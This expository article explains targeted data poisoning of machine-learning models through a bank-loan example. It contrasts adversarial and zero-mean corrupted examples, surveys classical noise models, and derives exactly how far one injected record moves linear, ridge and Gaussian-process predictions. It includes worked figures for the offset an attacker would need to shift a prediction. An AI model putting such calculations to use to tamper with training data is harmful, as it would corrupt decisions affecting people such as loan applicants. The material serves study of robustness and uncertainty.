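# Corrupting training data at a chosen test input: adversarial offsets, zero-mean noise and the reliability of predictions

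## What does it mean to corrupt training data at a chosen test input?

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the model makes errors that suit the tamperer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an adversary's control of part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples, and dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In one narrow form, someone adds a single bad example at exactly the input where the model will later make a prediction that matters. How far the prediction moves depends on the value attached to the bad example and on how strongly the untampered data already determined the prediction there.

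### Learning from examples

Suppose a bank has a record of each past loan, with the borrower's income, debts and years in employment, and the share of the loan the borrower repaid. Each record is a training example. Its input $x$ is the facts about the borrower, and its target value $y$ is the share repaid. The bank wants a rule that uses the same facts about a new applicant to predict accurately what share they will repay, and it lends if the prediction is high enough.

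Such a rule is called a model. It is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. In linear regression the parameters are weights. The model multiplies income by one weight and debts by another, then adds the results. A neural network chains many such steps, with simple non-linear operations between them, and may have billions of parameters.

Training means choosing the parameters, and for that the bank needs a measure of how badly a given choice does. With numerical targets a common measure is squared loss, the difference between the target value and the model's output, multiplied by itself. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, define training as minimising the average loss over the training set, which for squared loss is

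$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for the $i$-th input. For linear regression a formula gives the minimising parameters directly. For a neural network a computer has to search, nudging the parameters again and again in the direction that lowers the average.

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. An error of 2 percentage points adds 4 to the loss and an error of 20 adds 400, so training will give up some accuracy on many ordinary records to reduce one very large error. Duarte and colleagues warn that squared loss is therefore very sensitive to outliers. They add that the best possible predictor under squared loss returns the average target value for each input. If the file holds many borrowers of one kind, a well-fitted model will predict close to their average repayment,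 and a record with an extreme value will pull that average toward it.

Once trained, the model accepts inputs that were not in the file. The test input, $z$, is one of these, and consists of the facts on one particular application form. The clean prediction is the model's output at $z$ before anyone adds a corrupted example.

### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker may touch

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who wants approval and finds a way to change the bank's training set. The applicant fills in the form truthfully but corrupts the model. Lying on the form would be what researchers call evasion, which changes the test input and leaves the model as it was.

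A rival lender might tamper with the same file to make the bank's model useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) calls it indiscriminate. In an early version, attackers attacked spam filters by writing spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so that the filters would learn to distrust ordinary messages. The loan applicant needs an error on only one known input, which makes their attack targeted poisoning.

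A dishonest broker with many clients would prefer a backdoor. The attacker adds a distinctive pattern to some training examples and pairs it with a chosen target value, so that the trained model gives the desired answer for any later input with that pattern. The broker could make the bank's model predict full repayment whenever an employer's name is misspelled in a particular way, then sell that spelling to clients. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

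Targeted poisoning is the hardest of these to notice from the outside. Routine monitoring picks up a general loss of accuracy. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a targeted attack leaves little evidence there, because it is meant to change one prediction and leave the others intact. The bank could check its error rate every morning without detecting the attack.

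What the applicant can achieve also depends on how they can alter the file. They might add an invented borrower, overwrite a real one, or change only the column that shows what each borrower repaid. When that column holds categories, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", researchers call its values labels and this kind of tampering relabelling or label flipping. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines a separate class of adversary for each of these kinds of access, and further classes for one who deletes records and for one who both deletes and adds them.

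These differences affect how strong and how realistic an attack is. Xu and colleagues note that adding records is usually the realistic assumption, since an outsider rarely controls records already in the dataset. Replacing records makes the attack easier, because each replacement also removes an honest record that would have counteracted it. Gupta and colleagues argue that relabelling is a practical threat because label errors are common anyway, especially when labels come from external sources. In some settings the attacker can supply inputs but cannot choose their labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but the service decides whether to label it malicious. Attacks under this restriction are usually called clean-label poisoning.

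### An attacker who knows the test input

Ordinary learning theory justifies applying a rule fitted to old borrowers to new ones by assuming that the old records and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. A given rule's average loss on the records is then a noisy estimate of how well it will do on new cases. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares selecting a rule to picking an archer for a competition after watching each candidate take one shot. A poor archer may hit the bullseye by luck, and if there are enough poor archers, one probably will. The theory supplies bounds on how badly such luck can mislead.

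Those bounds guard only against bad luck. A clerk who mistypes one record in a thousand doesn't know who will apply next, so the mistakes scatter over the whole file and few fall near any given applicant. The dishonest applicant has that knowledge and can place every false record where it affects their own case. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, identify this as where the classical models stop applying, because training data that an adversary has modified based on the test instance are no longer independent of it.

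An attacker can sometimes corrupt training data without access to the computers that store it. Chornomaz and colleagues describe a social network whose recommendation system learns from users' behaviour. A business or political group can feed it fake likes, shares and comments, chosen to push certain content towards certain people.

They set out the general problem as a game, for predictions with two possible answers:

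1. The adversary picks the distribution from which the data will come.
2. A training set and one target example come from it, independently.
3. The adversary looks at both and alters up to a fixed share of the training set, the poisoning budget $\eta$.
4. The learner trains on the altered set.
5. The learner succeeds if the resulting model gives the right answer on the target example, and fails otherwise.

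The learner never finds out during training which input is the target, so it cannot give that input special protection.

The order of these moves changes what it means for a learning method to be accurate. Because the adversary can tamper with the training data anew for each target, the prediction for each target may come from a different model. Gao and colleagues therefore define the risk from such attacks for the whole training procedure rather than for a single trained model. In the bank's case, each of a thousand applicants might be able to get a loan if they were the only one to tamper, while each of the thousand resulting models would give the other 999 applicants much the same decisions as before. Testing a single trained model on a new batch of borrowers would not reveal this.

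### One example, placed at the test input

In the general game, the attacker decides how many records to corrupt and which inputs and targets to give them. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) removes nearly all of these choices. The paper is mainly about measuring the uncertainty in a neural network's output, and it uses an attacker as one way to interpret that measurement. This attacker adds a single example whose input is the test input itself. In the loan case, the applicant invents a past borrower whose income, debts and employment match the application exactly, and chooses only how much that borrower repaid. The difference between this target value and the clean prediction is the offset, $\delta$. The adversary may choose $\delta$, with no limit on its size, or $\delta$ may be random with a mean of zero.

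This is a somewhat artificial model of a real attacker. It is close to the reverse of clean-label poisoning, because the attacker can choose any target value but cannot choose the input. In a file of closed loans, an exact copy of a live application would look odd, and a repayment of 4,000 per cent would look even odder. An attacker who could also choose the input might do more damage with a different one. But the case does not require an attacker, since a faulty source that reports a wrong value at $z$ has the same effect on training as a person who picks that value on purpose.

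This case is treated separately because it is simple enough to solve. With the input fixed, the offset is a single number, and so is the resulting shift in the prediction. The relation between them can be calculated exactly for linear regression and approximately for neural networks.

The size of the shift also indicates how much honest data there is at the test input. Suppose that the bank's model averages the repayments of past borrowers whose details match the applicant's. If ten such borrowers repaid 70 per cent on average, adding an invented borrower who repaid everything raises the prediction to about 73 per cent. If there was only one such borrower, who repaid 70 per cent, the same addition raises it to 85 per cent. The size of the shift can therefore serve as a measure of how strongly the rest of the data constrains the prediction.

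A prediction that is hard to change may still be wrong. Hanneke and colleagues' definition of prediction stability requires only that the model's answer stay the same whatever the adversary does within the budget, not that it be correct. If ten thousand matching records all contain the same mistake, the prediction will be wrong, even though adding one invented borrower will hardly change it.

### Bias, variance and epistemic uncertainty

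Statisticians classify a trained model's errors by imagining that its training is repeated. Suppose the bank could collect a new file of the same size many times, train a model on each, and use each model to make a prediction for the same application. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the true value. It arises when the model is too simple for the pattern or when the records are consistently wrong in one direction, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove it.

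Variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. It is large when the training set is small, or when the model is flexible enough to fit chance variations in individual records. More data usually reduces it, because chance variations in different directions tend to cancel.

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. If the file contains few people like the applicant, many parameter settings fit it about equally well but give different predictions for this applicant. Schmitt and colleagues measure this uncertainty as the variance of the model's output across the settings that are plausible given the data. It is separate from the unpredictability of borrowers themselves. Two borrowers with identical details may repay different amounts, however many records the bank collects.

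In the example of the invented borrower, an offset that always points the same way pushes the prediction the same way each time, which adds bias, while a random offset with mean zero adds variance. In either case, how far the prediction moves depends on how much information the remaining data provide about the test input, as does epistemic uncertainty. Schmitt and colleagues start from the intuition that a prediction should be harder to move the more certain its parameters are. They formalize this by showing that, under their approximations, the quantity that gives the response to one bad example at $z$ also estimates the epistemic variance there.

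## How does an adversarial offset differ from zero-mean noise?

Schmitt and colleagues define their two kinds of bad example in almost the same words. Write $u_\theta(z)$ for the clean prediction. By their Definition 8, an example $(z, y)$ is δ-adversarial if its target value $y$ deviates from $u_\theta(z)$ by "some arbitrarily large value" $\delta$. By Definition 9, it is σ-noise-adversarial if $y$ deviates from $u_\theta(z)$ by "some zero-mean random variable" $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Either way,

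$$y = u_\theta(z) + \delta ,$$

and only the origin of $\delta$ differs: a deliberate choice for an adversarial point, and a random draw, typically about $\sigma$ in size, for a noisy point.

Both kinds of point enter training in the same way. Schmitt and colleagues add the term

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2N}\bigl(u_\theta(z)-y\bigr)^2$$

to the average loss, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the injected point counts about as much as an ordinary record, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it a fraction of a record.

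Retraining does not change the offset $\delta$. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay 70 per cent and the invented borrower repaid 100 per cent, then $\delta$ is 30 points. The retrained model may predict 73 per cent, which is only 27 points below the invented record, but $\delta$ is still 30.

To a first approximation, the model multiplies every offset by the same gain, $g$, whether a person or a random process produced it, so an offset $\delta$ shifts the prediction by $g\delta$. Shifts from zero-mean noise average to zero, which would hide their effect, so Schmitt and colleagues square them before averaging and get $g^2\sigma^2$.

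### What the noise is centred on

Measurement noise ordinarily scatters around the true value. The noise in Definition 9 scatters around the model's own prediction, which may be wrong.

Suppose borrowers with the applicant's exact details repay 60 per cent on average, while the bank's model predicts 70. Records of real borrowers like this will average 60, however widely they vary. Their offsets from the prediction therefore average −10, so they tend to pull the model toward the right answer. Points with zero-mean noise average 70, the same as the prediction, and don't pull the model in any consistent direction.

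A noisy point also carries no information about borrowers. To make one, a clerk looks up the bank model's prediction, adds a random number and files the result. Given the same model and random number, the clerk would file the same record whether such borrowers repaid 50 per cent on average or 90.

One such record may still improve the prediction by luck, since a modest negative offset would move the prediction toward 60. But if the clean prediction misses the truth by $e$, the record raises the expected squared error from $e^2$ to $e^2 + g^2\sigma^2$. A genuine measurement also adds noise, but it can reduce $e$ enough to lower the expected squared error overall.

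The two kinds of noise coincide only where the model's prediction is correct. There, an unbiased measurement scatters around both the truth and the prediction, and satisfies Definition 9.

### Sensors, coin tosses and long tails

Definition 8 also covers errors from a faulty thermometer. Suppose a weather model correctly predicts 20 degrees at $z$, and a thermometer that always reads 3 degrees too high adds a reading of 23 to the training data. The offset is +3, and a second reading would have the same offset, so the errors would not cancel. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider attackers but also faulty teachers, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors. They find it hard to justify assuming that such errors have a convenient form.

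A real thermometer would also fluctuate. If its offsets have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the expected squared shift is $g^2(m^2 + s^2)$. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the constant error accounts for nine tenths of this shift. Definitions 8 and 9 describe the extreme cases where $s$ and $m$ are zero, respectively, but most real faults have both a constant error and some fluctuation.

If the same thermometer had supplied all the training data, the model would predict 23, and a new reading of 23 would have an offset of zero. An offset measures the difference between a reading and the model's prediction, so it can't reveal an error the model has already learned.

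Conversely, an attacker can produce zero-mean noise on purpose by tossing a fair coin to choose between $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, which creates a noisy point with variance $\delta^2$. This wouldn't help the loan applicant on average, because tails lowers the prediction by as much as heads raises it. But a rival who only wants the bank's predictions to be wrong, and doesn't know which way the model errs, does no worse by tossing the coin than by choosing a sign.

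Nobody can tell from the value in the one extra record whether its author picked the sign or left it to the coin toss. The definitions therefore classify records by how they were produced.

Some random errors average zero but have infinite variance, such as those drawn from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. About one draw in a hundred from this distribution lies more than ten units from zero, which practically never happens with a standard normal distribution. Definition 9 excludes such noise because its formula requires a finite $\sigma^2$. Each shift is still finite, though, and the probability that it exceeds 5 points is still defined. The even heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution has no mean either, so shifts drawn from it don't average zero.

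Limiting the recorded values rules out infinite variance but may give the noise a nonzero mean. Suppose the bank's form accepts only repayments between 0 and 100 per cent, and the model predicts 90. Noise of plus or minus 20 points then produces a record of 100 or 70, because 110 is recorded as 100. The offsets are +10 and −20, which average −5.

Noise whose size depends on the input is less of a problem, because Definition 9 concerns only the noise at $z$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points in the records of self-employed borrowers and 5 in those of salaried borrowers, the right $\sigma$ for a self-employed applicant is 20. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would give about 14.6, which is too low for self-employed applicants and far too high for salaried ones.

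### When the target is a class label

Many loan files record only whether the borrower repaid, as a label $y$ of 1 or 0, and the model outputs a probability $p$ of repayment. Schmitt and colleagues state their definitions for squared loss on a numerical target. The natural way to apply them here is to use $y - p$ as the offset.

This also works for log loss, which classifiers use more commonly. Log loss is $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. A typical classifier computes a score $s$ and converts it to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of log loss with respect to the score is $p - y$, so the offset is, up to its sign, how strongly one record pushes on the score.

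An adversary now has only two offsets to choose from, $1-p$ and $-p$. If the model gives the applicant a probability $p = 0.9$ of repaying, a false "repaid" has an offset of only +0.1, while a false "defaulted" has one of −0.9. Neither offset can exceed one in size, because $p$ lies between 0 and 1. The log loss, however, is unbounded. At $p = 0.999$, a false "defaulted" has a log loss of 6.9 but an offset of −0.999. To push the prediction further, the adversary has to add more records or increase the weight of the existing one.

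Zero-mean noise is even more restricted. For $y - p$ to average zero, the label must be 1 with probability exactly $p$. The only noisy point is therefore one whose label comes from a draw on the model's own predicted probabilities. Its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) ,$$

so the prediction fixes $\sigma^2$, which for a numerical target could be anything.

Random mislabelling is generally not zero-mean. If a clerk tosses a fair coin for the label, the average offset is $\tfrac12 - p$, or −0.4 at $p = 0.9$. A clerk who records the true outcome but flips it with probability $r$ does less damage. If the model's $p$ is correct, the average offset is $r(1-2p)$, which is −0.08 at $p = 0.9$ with a flip rate of 10 per cent. Both kinds of error shift the prediction toward one half. The coin-tossed label contains no information about borrowers but still shifts the prediction in a predictable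 direction, so an uninformative record is not necessarily zero-mean.

| Predicted probability $p$ | Adversary's largest offset | Standard deviation of a label drawn from $p$ | Average offset of a coin-tossed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.1 | −0.49 |

At $p = 0.5$, either label differs from the prediction by one half, and the noisy point is the same as one from an attacker who picks the label by tossing a coin. As the model grows more confident, the adversary's best offset increases and the zero-mean noise shrinks. With more than two classes, the offset becomes a list with one entry per class, and it averages zero in every entry only if the label is drawn from the predicted probabilities.

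### Older models of bad data

Statisticians and learning theorists had earlier drawn similar distinctions for whole datasets. Their models specify a rate $\eta$ of bad examples and differ in how much an adversary can choose.

In the model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, examples come from a mixture, which Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, write as

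$$\mathcal{D}' = (1-\eta)\,\mathcal{D} + \eta\,\mathcal{E} .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the honest distribution and $\mathcal{E}$ is one the adversary picks. The adversary can make any input and label as likely as they wish among the bad examples, but must commit to $\mathcal{E}$ before any data exist.

In random classification noise, no adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. Each label flips independently with the same probability, which must be below one half because at one half the labels carry no information. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that occasionally go wrong. They consider the model appropriate when a reliable process selects the inputs and a separate, unreliable process labels them. It would not suit a noisy transmission line, which could corrupt the inputs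 too.

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed its theory. For each example, a biased coin toss determines whether the learner gets an uncorrupted example or whatever the adversary supplies. The adversary knows the examples so far but not the ones to come. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, removed that restriction by letting the adversary read the complete uncorrupted dataset before choosing which examples to replace. The adversary also partly controls the number of replacements, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*. Over many datasets, that number must follow the distribution that coin tosses would produce, but the adversary may make more replacements in the datasets where they do the most damage.

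| Model | Who chooses the input? | Who chooses the target value or label? | Who chooses the number of bad examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial point | Nobody: always $z$ | Adversary | Nobody: always one |
| Noisy point | Nobody: always $z$ | Chance, centred on the clean prediction | Nobody: always one |
| Huber's contamination | Chance, using the adversary's distribution | Chance, using the adversary's distribution | Chance, at rate $\eta$ |
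| Random classification noise | Chance, using the honest distribution | Chance, by flipping the true label | Chance, at rate $\eta$ |
| Malicious noise | Adversary | Adversary | Chance, at rate $\eta$ |
| Nasty noise | Adversary, who also picks which honest examples disappear | Adversary | Adversary, within a fixed overall distribution |

These choices strongly affect what a learner can achieve. Suppose the rate $\eta$ is 20 per cent and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Under random classification noise, the correct rule disagrees with the 20 per cent of examples whose labels flipped. Angluin and Laird show that a rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of inputs disagrees with a share $\eta + d(1-2\eta)$ of the examples. A rule that is wrong on a quarter of inputs therefore disagrees with 35 per cent of them, and with enough data the learner will pick the correct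 rule over it.

A malicious adversary can close this gap by placing all their examples among the quarter of inputs where the two rules differ, with labels that fit the wrong rule. The correct rule then disagrees with the adversary's examples, which make up 20 per cent of the data. The wrong rule disagrees with a quarter of the honest 80 per cent, which is also 20 per cent of the data, so the learner can't tell which rule is right. In general, the rules tie when they differ on a fraction $d = \eta/(1-\eta)$ of inputs, where $\eta$ is the adversary's share of the data. Blanc and colleagues give this fraction as the lowest error that a deterministic rule can achieve under malicious noise, for any class of rules that meets mild conditions.

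Under nasty noise the corresponding figure is $2\eta$, or 40 per cent here. The adversary picks a region that contains 40 per cent of the data and reverses half its labels, which leaves them evenly split. A malicious adversary, who can contradict an honest record but can't remove it, must corrupt more records to get the same result. An injected point has the same limitation, since every honest record at $z$ stays in the file.

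Older models limit how many examples are corrupted but not how badly. That is reasonable for class labels, because a single wrong label has a limited effect. A numerical target can be wrong by any amount, so Schmitt and colleagues fix the number of corrupted records at one and track the size of the error. Their noisy point also differs from random classification noise. A randomly flipped label starts from the truth and so retains some information at any flip rate below one half, whereas their noisy point starts from what the model already predicts.

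The models also differ in what the adversary knows. Blanc and Valiant proved that an adversary gains little from seeing the training sample before corrupting it. If an algorithm works against an adversary who commits to a corruption before seeing the sample, it can be made to work against one who sees the sample first by collecting a larger sample, polynomial in the original size, and training on a random subset of it.

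A dataset of fair coin tosses, half of which an adversary may change, illustrates the idea. An adversary who sees the tosses first can change the rarer outcome to the more common one, making the dataset all heads or all tails. No single distribution chosen in advance reproduces this result. But an adversary can achieve it without seeing the tosses by privately tossing a coin and then committing to "all heads" or "all tails".

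That theorem is about knowledge of the training data. Knowledge of the test input is a separate advantage, and Hanneke and colleagues note that the adversary in the work on malicious and nasty noise does not have it.

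## How far does one injected point move a linear model's prediction?

In linear regression, the gain has an exact formula that depends only on where the test input lies relative to the training inputs, not on any target values. A loan applicant who knew every past borrower's income, debts and years in employment, but not what any of them repaid, could work out how far an invented record would move the bank's prediction for each unit of offset.

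### Leverage

Write each input as a column of numbers that starts with a 1, so that the first weight acts as a constant, or intercept. The model's prediction at $z$, the weighted sum of its entries, is then $z^\top\theta$. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a table $X$. The leverage of the test input is

$$h = z^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} z .$$

$X^\top X$ is a sum over all the training records, so it grows as the bank collects more records and as those records become more varied. Leverage depends on the inverse of $X^\top X$, so more data means lower leverage. A model with only an intercept predicts the average of the $n$ target values, and in that case $X^\top X = n$ and the leverage is $h = 1/n$.

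For any model with an intercept, the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives a more readable form,

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1} ,$$

where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the average training input. This distance takes the data's own spread as its unit and allows for correlations between inputs. Suppose a bank has 100 records of income and debt, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a leverage of 0.05. An applicant who is two above on income and two below on debt has a leverage of 0.82, because hardly any past borrower combined the two in that way.

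Leverage depends on an input's distance from the centre of the data, not from the nearest record. If half the borrowers had very low incomes and half had very high ones, an applicant with a middling income would have low leverage, even though the bank had never lent to anyone like them. Confidence in a linear model's prediction for that applicant depends entirely on the assumption that a straight line joins the two groups.

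*Linear Model and Extensions* also shows that inputs in the training data have leverages between 0 and 1, with an average of $p/n$ for a model with $p$ weights. The leverage of a new test input can exceed 1.

### Adding the point

Least squares picks the weights at which the loss stops falling in every direction. Setting the slopes of the loss to zero gives the condition

$$X^\top X\,\theta = X^\top y ,$$

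where $y$ is the column of target values. The effect of an injected point at $z$, with target value $z^\top\theta + \delta$, follows in four steps.

1. The new record adds $zz^\top$ to the table on the left and $z(z^\top\theta+\delta)$ to the column on the right. The new weights $\theta'$ therefore satisfy
$$(X^\top X + zz^\top)\,\theta' = X^\top y + z(z^\top\theta + \delta) .$$

2. By the original condition, $X^\top y$ equals $X^\top X\,\theta$. Substituting this and collecting terms leaves
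$$(X^\top X + zz^\top)(\theta' - \theta) = z\,\delta .$$
The old target values have dropped out. If $\delta$ is zero, the weights stay as they were, because the model already fits the new record perfectly.

3. Solving for the change in the weights requires the inverse of the enlarged table. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives it in terms of the old inverse. With $A = X^\top X$,
$$(A + zz^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}zz^\top A^{-1}}{1 + z^\top A^{-1}z} .$$
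The denominator is $1+h$. Multiplying both sides by $z$ simplifies the right-hand side to $A^{-1}z/(1+h)$, so the weights change by $\delta A^{-1}z/(1+h)$.

4. Multiplying that change by $z^\top$ gives the shift in the prediction at $z$,
$$z^\top(\theta'-\theta) = \delta\,\frac{h}{1+h} .$$

The gain is therefore $h/(1+h)$. *Linear Model and Extensions* presents the result of the second step as the Gauss updating formula, a way to revise a regression as records arrive one at a time.

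The $1+h$ appears because the bad record pulls on the prediction in proportion to the gap left between them after training. If the prediction has moved a distance $s$ towards the bad record, that gap is $\delta - s$. The distance moved is $h$ times the gap, so $s = h(\delta - s)$, and solving for $s$ gives the formula again. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) write the effect of deleting a record in this form, as the product of the model's error on that record and the variance of the prediction when that record is left out.

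We can also treat $1/h$ as a number of honest records. Averaging $m$ matching borrowers gives $h = 1/m$ and a gain of $1/(m+1)$, the new record's share of the enlarged group, as in the earlier loan example. For a general linear model, $1/h$ need not be a whole number, but the gain is the same as if the bank had that many records at exactly $z$.

The shift in the prediction is proportional to the offset, however large, so an adversary can produce any prediction with a large enough offset. The lower the leverage, the larger the offset must be. If a bank fits a model with 20 weights to 10,000 records, the average leverage is 0.002. To raise a typical applicant's prediction from 70 to 80 per cent, an invented borrower would have to repay about 5,080 per cent of the loan. If the form accepts nothing above 100, a single record can raise the prediction by at most 0.06 points. One injected record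 is a serious threat to a linear model only if the dataset is small or the applicant is unusual.

Giving the injected point a weight $\varepsilon$ replaces $zz^\top$ with $\varepsilon zz^\top$ throughout, and the shift becomes

$$\delta\,\frac{\varepsilon h}{1+\varepsilon h} .$$

When $\varepsilon h$ is small this is close to $\delta\varepsilon h$, the first-order approximation that Schmitt and colleagues use for neural networks.

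*Insufficient Statistics Perturbation* (2024) uses the same algebra to publish a regression without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. The noise needed to hide a record depends on how far adding or removing it would move the answer, and the paper notes that the record's leverage and error determine that distance exactly.

### Five inputs on a line

Fit a line with an intercept to records at the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each input becomes a pair, $(1, x)$. The table $X^\top X$ then has 5 and 10 on its diagonal, which are the number of records and the sum of the squared inputs. Its other two entries are zero because the inputs sum to zero. Inverting it is just a matter of inverting 5 and 10, so

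$$h = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{z^2}{10} .$$

The table below gives the result for a test input in the middle of the data, one at the edge and one far outside.

| Test input $z$ | Leverage $h$ | Equivalent honest records, $1/h$ | Gain | Shift for an offset of 10 | Gap that remains | Offset needed for a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 26.7 |
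| 6 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.792 | 7.92 | 2.08 | 12.6 |

The first row is easy to check without matrices. The line's height at 0 is the average of the five target values, and a sixth value 10 above that average raises it by 10/6, or 1.67. At 6, the five original records together have only about as much weight as a quarter of a record, so the false record moves the prediction by nearly four fifths of its offset. The most damaging record also looks the least out of place after retraining, since the false record at 6 is only 2.08 from the new line, while one at 0 with the same offset is 8.33 away.

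Downweighting a suspect record helps least where its leverage is highest. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gain at 0 falls by almost half, from 0.167 to 0.091. At 6 it falls only from 0.792 to 0.655, because there is too little honest data there to offset even a half-weighted record.

Moving a straight line at one input also moves it at others. An offset of 10 at $z = 0$ lifts the entire line by 1.67. The same offset at $z = 6$ raises the slope by 1.25 and the intercept by 0.42, so the prediction rises by 2.92 at 2 and falls by 2.08 at −2. An applicant who attacks a linear model therefore changes other people's predictions too, though an applicant at $z = 6$ changes these much less than their own.

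Overwriting a record is more effective than adding one. If the adversary raises the target value of the existing honest record at $z = 2$ by 10 and adds nothing, the prediction there rises by 6, compared with 3.75 for an added record with an offset of 10. *Linear Model and Extensions* explains that a fitted value responds to its own target value in proportion to the record's leverage, which is 0.6 here. An added record has less effect because the honest record stays in the training data with its original target value.

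The bank might later find the false record and want to know how deleting it would change the prediction. The record's leverage in the enlarged dataset is $\ell = h/(1+h)$, the same number as the gain. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses Sherman–Morrison to recover the leverage without the record, which is $\ell/(1-\ell)$. At $z = 6$ that is 0.792/0.208, or 3.8 again. Multiplying by the remaining gap of 2.08 gives 7.92, so deleting the record exactly reverses the shift it caused. Without the division by $1-\ell$, the estimate would be only 1.65. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, add this division as a correction to first-order estimates.

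### The noisy point on the same line

Because a linear model's shift is exactly proportional to the offset, a noisy point's average shift is exactly zero. The root-mean-square shift, which is the square root of the average squared shift, is

$$\sigma\,\frac{h}{1+h} .$$

With $\sigma = 10$, this gives typical shift sizes of 1.67, 3.75 and 7.92 at the three test inputs, the same numbers as for the fixed shifts before. If the noise is normally distributed, about one shift in three is larger than the typical size. If a coin toss sets the noise to +10 or −10, every shift has exactly the typical size and only its sign varies.

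How much this matters depends on how noisy the clean prediction already was. Suppose the clean target values scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 10. The clean prediction then has variance $100h$ across datasets, as *Linear Model and Extensions* derives under the usual assumptions that errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An injected point with independent noise of $\sigma = 10$ adds $100h^2/(1+h)^2$ to that variance. A genuine new measurement at $z$, with the same standard deviation, would instead reduce the variance to $100h/(1+h)$.

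| Test input $z$ | Standard deviation of the clean prediction | After one noisy point | After one genuine measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 8.9 |

At 6, the clean prediction is already so unreliable that the noisy point makes it only slightly worse, despite the gain of 0.792. The bank mainly loses the improvement it would have gotten from a genuine record, which, with the same high gain, would have cut the standard deviation by more than half.

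### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared loss, usually $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty puts $\lambda$ on the diagonal of $X^\top X$ and changes nothing else in the derivation. The gain is therefore $h_\lambda/(1+h_\lambda)$, with

$$h_\lambda = z^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} z ,$$

where $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any positive penalty lowers the leverage.

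Many practitioners leave the intercept out of the penalty. On the five-point line, penalizing only the slope, with $\lambda = 10$, gives $h_\lambda = 1/5 + z^2/20$. The gain stays at 0.167 at 0, but falls from 0.375 to 0.286 at 2 and from 0.792 to 0.667 at 6.

The ridge penalty makes the prediction harder to move partly by shrinking the fitted slope, but this also biases the prediction. Here the penalty halves the slope. If the true slope is 5, the ridge line has an average slope of 2.5, and its prediction at 6 is on average 15 too low. An adversary would need an offset of about 19 to move the unpenalised line's prediction by that much.

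### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process model makes predictions without assuming that the unknown function is linear. It treats the function's values at different inputs as jointly normal random variables, usually with stronger correlations between values at nearby inputs. Given the data, the function's value at $z$ has a posterior mean, which is the prediction, and a posterior variance $s^2$, which measures the remaining uncertainty. In this model, each recorded target is the function's value plus zero-mean noise with variance $\tau^2$.

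*Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) gives the exact change in the prediction after one more observation. When the observation lies at the test input itself, the shift is

$$\delta\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2} .$$

The new prediction is the old one plus a correction. As *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) explains for the simplest case, an observation higher than expected raises the estimate and a lower one reduces it, provided the observed input and the one being predicted are positively correlated. An input is always positively correlated with itself, so at $z$ the correction goes in the direction of the offset. Its size depends on how large the model's uncertainty at $z$, $s^2$, is relative to the noise in the record, $\tau^2$.

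Least squares is a special case. Suppose that before the data every set of weights is equally plausible, and that the noise is normal with variance $\tau^2$. The posterior variance of the prediction is then $s^2 = \tau^2 h$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\frac{\tau^2 h}{\tau^2 h + \tau^2} = \frac{h}{1+h} ,$$

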